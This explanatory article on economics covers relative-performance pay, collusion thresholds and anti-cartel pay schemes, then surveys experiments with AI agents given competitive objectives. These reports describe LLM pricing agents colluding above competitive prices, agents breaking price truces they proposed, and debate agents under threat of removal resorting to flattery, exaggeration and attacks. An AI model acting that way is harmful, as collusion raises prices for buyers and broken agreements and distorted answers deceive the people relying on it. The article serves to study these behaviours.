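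The size of the effect is harder to explain. In their model, the weight on rivals' profit is never greater than the weight on the firm's own, but in the data it was almost four times as large at the median. For chief executives alone, the figures were 3.1 cents for the firm's own return and 40.3 cents for rivals'. Executives' shares in their own firms explain part of this gap. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy had estimated in 1990 that a chief executive's shareholdings gained about $2.50 for each $1,000 that shareholders gained. If that still held, chief executives' total incentive to raise rivals' returns was about a sixth as strong as their incentive to raise their own firm's.

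The pattern may have other causes. For instance, a firm in a booming industry may have to pay more to keep its managers, whether or not its owners want softer competition. Concentration is also a rough measure of how easily buyers can switch between products. When Aggarwal and Samwick defined rivals much more broadly, the pattern disappeared in their main regressions but remained in those less sensitive to extreme salaries. Aggarwal and Samwick (1998), in *The Other Side of the Tradeoff*, accounted for each firm's risk and again found little support for the idea that boards filter out shocks by comparing executives with other firms.

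Some companies have used other measures to reward managers for gaining on rivals. Ritz found market share among the criteria for executive pay in the 2004 shareholder statements of General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. General Motors' board described the company's targets as "very aggressive", and in June 2005 its discounts averaged $7,032 per vehicle, compared with $4,022 at Toyota. Ritz picked these industries because managers there watch market share closely, so the sample is weak evidence of how common such bonuses are. None of the firms Ritz examined tied pay to the difference between its own profit and its rivals'.

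## Can rivals who want to beat each other still collude?

In the duopoly with no costs and a price of 120 minus total output, two firms earn the most together if each produces 30, which makes the price 60 and earns each firm 1,800. If they meet only once and one firm produces 30, the other's most profitable output is 45, which earns it 2,025. Firms that meet every period have a reason to keep producing 30, because a rival can respond to cheating by producing more from then on.

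Suppose each firm produces 30 until either deviates, after which both produce the Nash output of 40 forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. A firm that cheats gains 225 once, then loses 200 in every later period because it earns 1,600 instead of 1,800.

Whether a firm gains by cheating depends on its discount factor, δ (delta), which is the weight it puts on next period's payoff. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 today, and 100 in the period after that is worth 81. Losing 200 in every later period is equivalent to losing 200 × δ/(1 − δ) today. The firms can collude if this loss is at least 225, which requires a δ of at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

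### No joint gain to protect

Now suppose both firms maximize relative profit. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011) point out in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that relative payoffs turn any symmetric two-player game into a zero-sum game. The game is still zero-sum when repeated, so no agreement can make both firms better off.

Threats of later punishment don't deter cheating either, however patient the firms are. A firm that produces 60 while its rival produces 30 earns 900 more than the rival. If it keeps producing 60, it cannot earn less than the rival in any later period, whatever the rival does, so the rival can never win back the 900.

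### How patient must the firms be?

If the weight on the rival's profit is below 1, the firms do have something to gain from colluding. Let each manager maximize own profit minus λ times the rival's profit. The manager's payoff in one period is then:

- (1 − λ) × 1,800 if both firms collude;
- 225(3 − λ)² if the manager cheats, for which the best output is 45 + 15λ;
- 14,400(1 − λ)²/(3 − λ)² after collusion has ended and each firm produces 120/(3 − λ).

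Collusion lasts if the one-time gain from cheating is no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times the loss in each later period. Substituting the three payoffs and simplifying gives

δ ≥ (3 − λ)² / (17 − 14λ + λ²).

This is the equal-weights case of a formula that *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes* (Guigou and de Lamirande, 2015) derives for any two weights from 0 to 1.

| Weight λ | Payoff from colluding | Payoff from cheating | Payoff afterwards | Gain from cheating | Loss per later period | Lowest δ for collusion |
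|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 1,600 | 225 | 200 | 0.53 |
| 1/3 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 900 | 400 | 300 | 0.57 |
| 1/2 | 900 | 1,406 | 576 | 506 | 324 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 992 | 33 | 812 | 147 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 | none |

Matsumura and Matsushima (2012), in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior*, had already shown that a larger weight λ makes collusion less stable. Spiteful firms compete harder once collusion ends, which makes the punishment for cheating worse. But cheating also becomes more tempting, because the manager values the harm to the rival, and this temptation grows faster than the punishment. Once λ passes about a half, the punishment starts to shrink, because a manager who wants so much to reduce the rival's profit minds a loss less when both firms share it.

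Matsumura and Matsushima contrast this with the more familiar way of making competition tougher, having firms choose prices instead of quantities. If two ordinary profit maximizers sell identical goods, a firm that slightly undercuts the collusive price takes the whole market. It gains almost 1,800 once and then loses 1,800 in every later period, because the price falls to cost. The threshold is 1/2, slightly below the 9/17 for quantities, so collusion is slightly easier to sustain even though price competition is much fiercer.

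The minimum discount factor needed for collusion rises slowly with λ until λ is close to 1. Firms with a discount factor of 0.9 can collude at any weight up to about 0.94. That discount factor corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 per cent per period, so even firms that took a year to notice cheating could be this patient. Real cartels also break down for reasons outside the model, such as undetected cheating, but on this calculation a moderate concern with relative profit would seldom prevent collusion.

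*Collusion stability in a differentiated Cournot duopoly with payoff interdependence* (Tsukahara, 2017) finds that closer substitutes always make collusion harder for ordinary profit maximizers but can make it easier for firms that compare profits. Suppose the price of each good is 120 minus its own output and half the other firm's. The threshold discount factor is then 0.51 for λ = 0 and 0.63 for λ = 1/2. Making the goods identical raises the threshold to 0.53 for λ = 0 but lowers it to 0.61 for λ = 1/2.

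*Collusive Stability with Relative Performance and Network Externalities* (2024) reports an exception for products that become more valuable as more people use them. If this network effect is strong enough, the paper claims, a larger λ makes collusion more stable. But the reversal begins exactly where the model's formula starts to give negative output after collusion breaks down, so it doesn't seem to describe a market that could exist.

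Relative pay can also destabilize collusion among a firm's suppliers. *Relative-Performance Delegation Destabilizes Upstream Collusion* (Lee, Wang and Sun, 2022) models two manufacturers that sell to two retailers, whose owners choose how much weight their managers put on the other retailer's profit. Retailers with such managers compete harder, so a manufacturer gains more by secretly cutting its wholesale price. If the retailers' goods are close substitutes (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), the manufacturers' threshold for collusion is 0.61, compared with 0.52 when the retailers maximize only their own profit.

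### Managers with different weights

Real pay contracts differ from firm to firm. Guigou and de Lamirande cite a study of 494 large American companies, 34 per cent of which tied managers' pay to relative performance. Among these, the share of performance pay that depended on the comparison ranged from 10 to 100 per cent.

These differences help firms collude. Suppose one manager has λ = 1 and the other has λ = 0. Without collusion, they produce 60 and 30 and their firms earn 1,800 and 900. If they agree to produce 40 and 20 instead, the firms earn 2,400 and 1,200. The first manager's lead grows from 900 to 1,200 and the second manager's profit grows from 900 to 1,200, so both are better off. A pure relative maximizer can collude as long as the rival isn't one too.

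The threshold for this pair is 4/7, or about 0.57, lower than the 0.61 for two managers with λ = 1/2. Guigou and de Lamirande prove that, for a given average weight, collusion becomes easier as the two weights move apart. Their formula also gives 4/7 for every pair of weights that profit-seeking owners might choose in the previous section's duopoly, from 1/3 each to 1 and 0. Such delegation makes collusion only slightly harder than between ordinary profit maximizers.

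### Paying managers not to collude

If two pure relative maximizers cannot collude, a government could try to prevent cartels by changing how firms pay their managers. Carl Lundgren applied for a patent on this idea in 1988 and published an article about it in 1996. His *Method and Apparatus for Preventing Oligopoly Collusion* (2006) describes a scheme in which a manager might receive a fixed sum plus a share of the difference between the firm's profit and its rivals' average profit. Lundgren also expects that managers would have less reason to lobby together for a law that raises every firm's profit equally, because it would leave relative profits unchanged.

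With three or more firms, the relative payoffs still add up to zero, so the whole industry cannot gain by colluding, but two firms might join forces against a third. Lundgren states that they have a reason to do so only if costs differ, and the three-firm market supports this. Suppose the third firm always produces 40, and the other two produce S between them. As long as the price is above zero, the third firm's relative payoff is (80 − S)²/2, which is never negative, so the other two cannot get ahead of it, however they coordinate.

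Now suppose each unit costs the third firm 12 to produce and costs the other two nothing. If all three act alone, the price is 4, the average of their marginal costs, and the two low-cost firms each have a relative payoff of 216. If those two coordinate, they cut their output from about 41 each to about 39, and the price rises to 8. Their relative payoffs rise to 224 each, while the third firm's falls from −432 to −448. Each of the two could gain more by cheating on the other, so both must also be patient for the agreement to last. Lundgren suspects, but has not proved, that such alliances would be weaker than ordinary cartels, and wants antitrust law to keep prohibiting them.

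### Would the scheme work?

Owners would have no reason to adopt the scheme, since in the duopoly each earns 1,800 from a cartel and would earn nothing under it. Lundgren's patent allows for a public body to set the pay, which seems necessary. That body would also have to offset any incentive from the manager's own shares, which gain value when a cartel succeeds. Bringing λ close to 1 would not be enough, because firms with a discount factor of 0.9 can still collude at λ = 0.9.

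Managers could also agree to work less. If they all reduce their effort equally, their relative profits stay the same and so does their pay. Lundgren thinks this is unlikely because managers at different companies cannot easily check how hard the others are working.

Sabotage is a more serious concern, since a manager on relative pay gains from anything that hurts a rival. Lundgren replies that the law already punishes sabotage, that rivals would investigate and report it, and that the scheme could cancel any extra pay a manager gained from it. But managers can do a lot of harm legally. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer-Harming Disclosures*, find that firms that judge their chief executives by relative share performance routinely publish information that lowers other firms' share prices, and sometimes name those firms. They tend to target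 the firms whose losses would benefit the chief executive most. The prices do not recover afterwards, which suggests the information is accurate, so it would be hard to punish anyone for publishing it.

The scheme could also drive firms out of business. If each firm in the three-firm market had a fixed cost of 400, each would lose 400 per period when price equaled marginal cost. Lundgren accepts this and proposes that the government subsidize such industries until they break even. Dividing the subsidy equally would leave relative profits unchanged, so a mistake in its size would not affect managers' decisions. Taxpayers would have to fund the subsidy unless the government taxed the industry's own sales, which Lundgren concedes would push prices back above marginal cost.

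### Relative pay inside cartels

Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, predicted that relative pay would be more common among cartel members, whereas Lundgren's argument might lead us to expect little of it there. They reasoned that boards like relative pay because it filters out shared luck, but sometimes avoid it because it encourages managers to hurt rivals even when this lowers their own firm's profit. A cartel limits what managers can do to rivals, so its members can use relative pay more safely.

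They combined records of cartels that American and European authorities had caught with data on chief executives' pay at 2,026 large companies from 1998 to 2014. Of these, 106 belonged to a cartel at some point. Cartel members were about 60 per cent more likely than other firms to compare their chief executive with a group of peers, although the paper elsewhere gives the figure as about twice as likely. They were about 130 per cent more likely to do so in the more concentrated industries, where a firm can do its rivals more damage, but there was no difference in the less concentrated ones.

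Cartel members also chose peers that sold more similar products, and were unusually likely to choose fellow members of the same cartel. But they were no more likely than other firms to use a broad benchmark such as the S&P 500 index, which a single manager can hardly lower. This pattern fits the sabotage explanation better than a general preference for relative pay among cartel members.

Differences between firms might affect both their pay policies and their willingness to join a cartel, so Bloomfield and colleagues looked at what happened when the authorities broke a cartel up. Firms rarely stop using relative pay, but they were about five times as likely to stop just after their cartel ended. The percentages in the paper imply that this estimate rests on roughly a dozen cases at most, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

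Relative pay could instead have pushed firms into cartels, by making competition so costly that managers looked for a way to avoid it. The timing counts against this, because cartel membership was associated with later use of relative pay but not with earlier use. Among firms outside cartels, those that used relative pay had higher sales, costs and advertising relative to their assets, and spent more for each dollar of sales. Bloomfield and colleagues found no such link among cartel members, but with only 708 yearly observations of these firms, they could have missed a modest one.

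These results support the objection that owners avoid relative pay when it would make their managers too aggressive. They also show that relative pay and collusion can coexist, as we would expect from the thresholds above when the weight on rivals' profit is well below 1. They are weaker evidence about Lundgren's scheme, under which managers would care only about relative profit. The cartel members' boards chose relative pay voluntarily and had no reason to choose a weight that would break up a profitable cartel. And if relative pay had stopped some firms from forming a cartel, they would appear in the data only as firms that never belonged to one.

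## How do AI agents behave when told to outperform rivals?

A company that lets an AI agent set its prices or output can give the agent a relative objective in one sentence, without designing a pay contract. Most of the agents in the experiments below are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and receive their instructions as a written prompt.

The table shows the outcomes the theory would predict if agents did exactly what such a prompt asked. The three-firm market has a price of 120 minus total output, and the contest has three players, constant returns and a prize of 900. All the agents have the same objective and play once.

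| Objective in the prompt | Market price | Total spending in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 30 | 600 |
| Own profit minus half the rivals' average | 17.1 | 750 |
| Own profit minus the rivals' average | 0 | 900 |

The contest figures come from the formula V(n − 1 + λ)/n², which is the amount each of n players with weight λ spends competing for a prize worth V.

Patient agents that meet repeatedly can still collude at a weight of a half, so a price above 17.1 would not prove that they had ignored the prompt. They cannot collude at a weight of 1, so a persistently high price there would be much stronger evidence that they were pursuing a different objective.

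### What agents do when asked for profit

Language models that seek absolute profit often end up with prices above the Nash level. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), models chose both their output and how much to invest in lowering production costs. When they faced one another, they produced less than the Nash output, and the price sometimes reached twice the Nash level. The same models, especially GPT-4, chose close to the best output against simple programs that either repeated the Nash output or responded to the previous period. So their low output against one another doesn't seem to be because they couldn't work out what was profitable.

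Agents' behavior depends on the time horizon they are given and on hints in the prompt. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game and in a game where agents bid for shares of a resource. Agents that maximized profit for the current round alone moved to the Nash equilibrium. When the goal was total profit over many rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the prompt also explained how everyone could gain by bidding less, two agents came close to the highest joint payoff.

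Yao and colleagues then fitted a formula to the agents' choices. The formula gives positive weight to other agents' payoffs, which is the opposite of spite, and penalizes actions that differ from theirs. The weight on others' payoffs fell almost to zero as soon as an opponent broke the cooperative pattern.

Results also vary by model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets in which four firms set prices for 200 periods, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. The firms captured 79 per cent of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit when all four used Claude, 72 per cent with Gemini and 24 per cent with DeepSeek. GPT firms captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

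Changing a prompt's wording can move prices even if the objective stays the same. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat an experiment by Fish and colleagues. Both prompts asked for long-run profit, but the first warned against undermining profitability, while the second encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Prices ended above the Nash level in 76 per cent of the 21 markets with the first prompt and in 29 per cent of the 21 with the second. The average price with the second prompt was below the Nash level, although the prompt didn't ask the agents to outperform their rivals.

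Agents' behavior also depends on the information they receive. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that chose a price every period and saw the full history of rivals' prices could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated their probabilities of choosing each price, moved towards the Nash outcome.

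Profit-seeking agents can also break the agreements they make, so undercutting a partner is not enough to show that an agent is pursuing a lead over its rivals. In a simulation run by the company Andon Labs, three models managed competing vending machines for a year and could email one another. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

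### A prompt to outperform Firm B

*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) compares a competitive prompt with one about efficiency. For ten rounds, two Gemini agents each ran a firm and chose how much of two products to make. With the efficiency prompt, each firm had taken over one product by the second round, whereas with the competitive prompt the firms had only partly specialized by the fifth.

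This result fits the idea that agents collude less when they try to beat each other, but it is weak evidence. Jain and Kiran describe only one ten-round market for each prompt, and the same prompt might have given a different result in another run. They also changed five parts of the prompt at once. The competitive version described the market as competitive and asked the agent to dominate it, use aggressive tactics and capture market share. Any of these phrases could have caused the difference in results.

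The competitive prompt also didn't state a relative objective. It told the agent to "maximize your profit by outperforming your competitor", which makes beating Firm B a means to profit. An agent could reasonably read this as a request for profit, for a lead over its rival or for sales, and these can require different output levels. The agents couldn't see the rival's profit, so they had no direct way to check whether they were ahead.

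Specialization is a poor measure of collusion as well. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues similar to the earlier ones that Jain and Kiran built on. Two profit-seeking firms made the same two products. Each could make one for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. In all ten runs with these costs, the firms divided the market, each concentrating on the product it made more cheaply. Some of this specialization would happen without collusion, because a fierce price war would also leave each product to the firm that made it more cheaply.

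The theory predicts that relative maximizers in that market will specialize less than profit maximizers, and Jain and Kiran found a difference in that direction. Suppose the price of each product starts at 100 and falls in a straight line as output rises, and no firm reaches its capacity. Two profit maximizers would charge about 63, and the lower-cost firm would sell 64 per cent of each product. Two relative maximizers would charge 45, and the lower-cost firm would sell only 55 per cent, because its rival would keep selling at a loss of 5 a unit to hold the price down. But the article gives neither costs nor prices, so we can't tell whether the competitive agents' prices were close to 45.

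### Competitive words, ordinary objectives

Other experiments use the language of rivalry without instructing agents to maximize relative payoff. In a prompt from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents each decide how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. The competitive version describes the other players as rivals but sets the agent's goal as maximizing its own earnings.

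Changing the objective in this game would not reveal much, because an agent should contribute nothing whether it cares only about its own earnings or only about its lead. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 per token and each of the others gains 0.4. The game can show whether the word "rivals" makes agents less generous, but not whether they would give up earnings to get ahead.

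*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares prompts that describe the same payoffs either as business or as sharing between friends. Across three models and four games, the friendly description raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points. This estimate is recalculated from published rates rather than drawn from a new experiment, and it is deliberately scaled down to be cautious. Even so, a researcher who adds "beat your competitor" to a prompt has to separate the effect of the new goal from the effect of the business language.

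*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asks models for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) classifies agents' reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. It omits the competitive type on the grounds that its agents maximize their own payoff, not the difference between their payoff and their rivals'.

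Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the harshest competitive prompt in *The Hunger Game Debate*. They told debating agents that the game was zero-sum, with one winner, and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model scored the agents' answers for flattery, alarmist language, exaggerated claims and attacks on others. The table compares ordinary and competitive debates among four leading models of the time.

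| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays: score for competitive behaviour | 0.27 | 1.18 |
| Persuasive essays: factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Persuasive essays: debates that drifted off topic | 14.7% | 80.7% |
| Search questions: score for competitive behaviour | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Search questions: correct answers | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The agents behaved much worse when the question had no right answer to determine the winner. Comments from an impartial judge lowered the score on the essays from 1.18 to 0.71. The score was lower still, at 0.10, on the search questions, which had correct answers.

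This is good evidence that language models respond to a prompt about winning, and that the response can spoil the work. It is weaker evidence about spite in the economic sense, because the agents had no profit to give up. Ma and colleagues also introduced the single prize and the threat of removal together, so either could have caused the change.

### Giving an agent a weight on others' payoffs

A few experiments come closer to the formula by borrowing a psychological measure called social value orientation. It expresses a person's concern for others as an angle. At 0 degrees only one's own payoff counts, at 45 degrees others' average payoff counts equally, and at −45 degrees it counts equally but as a bad thing. The weight on rivals' profit is therefore

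λ = −tan(angle),

so −45 degrees is full relative-payoff maximization.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) assigned such angles to agents that competed to lead a group. The group harvested a shared resource that regrew after each round but ran out if the agents took too much. "Competitive" leaders had angles from about −12 to −45 degrees, which corresponds to λ from 0.21 to 1. The more self-interested leaders were less cooperative, as they were prompted to be. But the other agents had no assigned orientation, and they mostly elected leaders who favoured the group. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to a shared resource when everyone using it wants to finish ahead.

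An earlier simulation, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), gave angles to the players themselves. In Port of Mars, a game in which players collect points while keeping a shared settlement alive, players with low angles more often asked for more than they offered in trades. The paper suggests that models may nonetheless have a built-in prosocial tendency that the prompt cannot fully override. Another explanation it offers is that the simulated players communicated more consistently than people do.

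*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever stops takes three quarters of it. Models given more prosocial instructions generally continued for longer, so they could turn a stated concern for others into suitable choices, though imperfectly. In one version of the game, a player that chose at random matched human behaviour better than six of the eight models.

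However, we can't use this game to distinguish self-interest from a wish to win. A player who stops immediately gets 30, and the other player gets 10. If the first player continues and the other stops next, the first gets 20 and the other gets 60. A player who expects the other to stop next should therefore stop first, whether the goal is to earn more or to finish ahead.

A menu of payoffs can distinguish the two. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose how many points they and another model would receive. One menu had four options, with the chooser's points listed first: (5, 7), (4, 1), (2, −2) and (−1, −6). An agent should choose the first option if its λ is below 1/6, the second if λ is between 1/6 and 2/3, the third if λ is between 2/3 and 3/4, and the fourth if λ is above 3/4.

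Ramamoorthy and colleagues found that some models gave up points to reduce the other model's advantage, while others took as many points as they could. The experimenters told the models whether they were ahead or behind but did not ask them to win. The other model's choices were hypothetical, so an agent had no reason to expect its choice to change anyone's behaviour. Ramamoorthy and colleagues write that a model's own points and its lead rise together in this menu, but the two move in opposite directions, so their interpretation of the choices calls for some caution.

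### A relative reward in an auction

The clearest use of relative profit as an objective involves an older kind of AI agent that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates two refineries that bid for pollution permits. The agents use Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much future reward each action will bring.

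When the reward was the refineries' combined profit, the agents learned to bid so that the average permit price fell to zero. They earned $19.49 million in total over five rounds of permits. When each agent's reward was its own profit minus the other's, the price stayed well above zero and eventually fluctuated around $550.

The refineries are buyers here, so competition raises the price instead of lowering it. In this auction, the winner's payment depends on the other bids, so an agent that expects to lose can bid higher to make its rival pay more, at the risk of winning a permit it doesn't want at that price.

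The result agrees with the theory, but it compares two very different rewards. With one rival, shared profit corresponds to λ = −1 and relative profit to λ = 1. The comparison therefore combines the effect of ending cooperation with the effect of adding spite, and only the second matters to a company choosing between maximizing its own profit and maximizing its relative profit. It also involves just two simple learners in one simulated auction, which is little basis for predicting how language models would bid.

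### Would agents overspend in a contest?

There is even less evidence for the prediction about contests. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between language models and people, found none that used a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction.

The resource game in Yao and colleagues' experiment has the same payoffs as a Tullock contest with constant returns, so that contest's equilibria provide a baseline. Two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2. Each gets a share in proportion to its bid, and both pay what they bid. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both agents instead maximized their payoff relative to the other's, each would bid 1 and earn nothing.

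The agents with the cooperative hint did the opposite. In one round, the first bid 0.1 and the second 0.2, earning 0.57 and 1.13. The first agent then kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that it was still earning more than before and that its opponent would probably follow. Against a bid of 0.2, a profit maximizer looking only at the next round would have bid about 0.43, and a relative maximizer about 0.69. Accepting half a rival's payoff because both agents are doing better is very far from relative maximization, although the prompt had encouraged cooperation.

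A test of whether relative maximizers spend more than ordinary players would work best with two agents, because extra spending is much easier to detect when ordinary players leave more of the prize unspent. According to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), N ordinary players together spend (N − 1)/N of the prize, so two leave half of it unspent and ten leave only a tenth.

The test would also need to run the same model with a prompt that asks only for profit, because some models overspend even without being told to outperform rivals. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports on auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed the equilibrium bid, they bid too high 86 to 98 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons before answering, always bid within 2 per cent of the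 equilibrium.

### More room for prices to fall

Economists usually measure the effect of a relative objective from the Nash equilibrium. If profit-seeking agents start from a more cooperative outcome, an instruction that made them relative maximizers would have a larger effect. In the three-firm market, the price would fall by 60 from the collusive level, compared with 30 from the Nash level, and buyers would gain 5,400 instead of 3,150.

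In Lee's market, where each unit costs 1 to produce, the same calculation predicts that four relative maximizers would each charge 1.25, compared with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Each firm would earn about 0.062, down from 0.082 at the Nash equilibrium. The firms that used Claude earned about 0.176, and a fall from that level to 0.062 would be almost six times as large. This prediction assumes agents that follow the instruction perfectly, and Lee did not test such an agent.

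Telling only one agent to outperform its rivals could have a different effect. Deshpande and Jacobson's models adjusted well to opponents that produced the Nash output. If they adjusted equally well to an agent that maximized relative profit, that agent could gain as they cut their output, as in the duopoly where only one firm maximizes relative profit. But if a model matched its opponent's aggression, as Yao and colleagues' agents did when they stopped cooperating, both would earn less.

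### Why an agent might not follow the instruction

An agent needs some estimate of its rivals' profits to maximize its lead over them. Lee's agents saw every firm's price but only their own quantity and profit, and some of Bichler and colleagues' agents didn't see rivals' prices either. If firms were identical, an agent could work out its lead from prices and quantities, but if costs differed or demand were unknown, it might have to guess. A vague instruction to "outperform" would also let it choose any measure it could see, such as market share.

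Some models may also fail to understand the game. Three of the eight models that Saponara and colleagues tested passed a comprehension test less than 23 per cent of the time. All eight ran without step-by-step reasoning, and Lee used the cheapest models with reasoning set as low as possible. Stronger models might follow a relative objective more accurately, just as GPT-5-mini bid more accurately than the older models.

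A tendency towards fairness could make an agent give up some of the lead over rivals that it was told to seek. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, asked freely downloadable models to divide a sum between themselves and someone else. Most chose nearly equal splits, and their estimated inequality aversion was stronger than is typical for people.

The tendency changed when Cook and colleagues presented the same decision as a currency exchange, with the models keeping more for themselves. Assigning the models a personality had less effect. This suggests that a company that wanted an agent to maximize its relative payoff might get better results by giving it a payoff formula than by telling it to be ruthless.

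Few companies may keep telling their agents to outperform rivals for long. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) repeatedly rewrote agents' prompts to increase profit. The resulting agents colluded more stably, including in markets with different demand. A company that revised its prompts this way would probably drop an instruction to beat its rivals once it noticed how much the resulting price war was costing.

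## Can ranking AI agents against each other in training make them spiteful?

A company that tells an agent to beat its rivals gives it a relative objective directly. Developers can also favour spiteful behaviour without asking for it, by keeping or copying the agents that score highest. This can happen even if the agents have no information about the comparison, just as Schaffer's firms could become spiteful without trying to outperform their rivals.

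AI agents are compared in tournaments that reward the winner, in self-play (where a model trains against copies of itself), and in populations of competing agents, from which researchers copy the best performers. Users may also switch to whichever agent tops a ranking. Such comparisons favour spite if there are only a few agents and they can lower one another's scores. Ireland's formula for firms also applies to AI agents. If N agents are compared and they play in groups of n, the weight on rivals' payoff is (n − 1)/(N − 1).

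| What someone compares | Players per game (n) | Agents compared (N) | Weight on rivals' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts at the same task | 1 | any number | 0 |
| Six agents in one shared game | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Four entrants that meet in pairs | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Forty entrants that meet in pairs | 2 | 40 | 0.03 |
| Pricing agents of three firms in one market | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Pricing agents of 300 firms in 100 such markets | 3 | 300 | 0.01 |

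The last two rows show that the outcome depends heavily on whether firms look only at their direct competitors or also at other markets when choosing an agent. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models users who copy the choices of more successful users. When it averages each agent's score over many random groups, selection favours strategies that earn a lot against arbitrary opponents.

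### Selection without spite

Some training methods have a model attempt the same problem several times and reward the attempts that score above the group's average. When the attempts run separately, none can lower another's score. An attempt can increase its lead only by scoring higher itself, so this relative reward favours the same behaviour as an absolute reward would. That changes if the attempts share something, such as a computer that one attempt could slow down for the others, or a judge who reads them all and could be influenced by one to mark the others down.

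*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a population of this harmless kind. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their instructions, answered the same arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents how the market paid them or how they were doing.

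In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The instructions that survived in that market included "You are a silent calculator". When the experimenters removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant over ten runs.

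Selection therefore changed the agents' behaviour greatly, and in the second market it ruined their work. But neither market rewarded spite, because no agent could reduce another's balance.

### A habit that wins at one table

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied agents that do affect one another. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they all lose their savings with probability p. All six face the same risk, so whoever contributes least has the highest expected payoff in the group, unless loss is certain.

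At p = 0.9, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did as well as the game allows. They each contributed 20, just enough to reach the target, and kept 20. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, it earned 9.52 and the other five earned 9.16 each. The Qwen agent earned 10.48 less than a Gemini agent would have in its place, but it reduced each of the others' payoffs by 10.84, so it finished ahead of them.

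Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from these games to simulate populations in which agents tend to copy higher earners. In a population of six, Qwen had the largest long-run share, 47 per cent. Groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if models were picked at random. Stronger selection reduced the success rate to 1 per cent. In a population of 30, Gemini took over completely and every group reached the target.

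One extra agent reverses the advantage. Suppose the population has six Gemini agents and one Qwen agent, and six of the seven play at a time. The Qwen agent is in five of every six games that a Gemini agent plays, so each Gemini agent averages 20 − 10.84 × 5/6, or about 11, while the Qwen agent still earns 9.52. Huynh and colleagues find the same threshold in their full calculation for p = 0.9, where Gemini wins in any population of seven or more.

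Of the experiments with language models, this one matches Schaffer's theory most closely, but the selection was only calculated, and no model was retrained. Each payoff is an average over only 10 or 20 games with one version of the prompt. When selection is weak, no model has a clear lead in the small population.

Qwen usually contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round, and it did so as often when the group needed the contribution as when it did not. This looks like a habit tied to the round number, so it does not seem to have been aimed at hurting anyone either. Selection favoured the habit because it happened to hurt the others more than it hurt Qwen.

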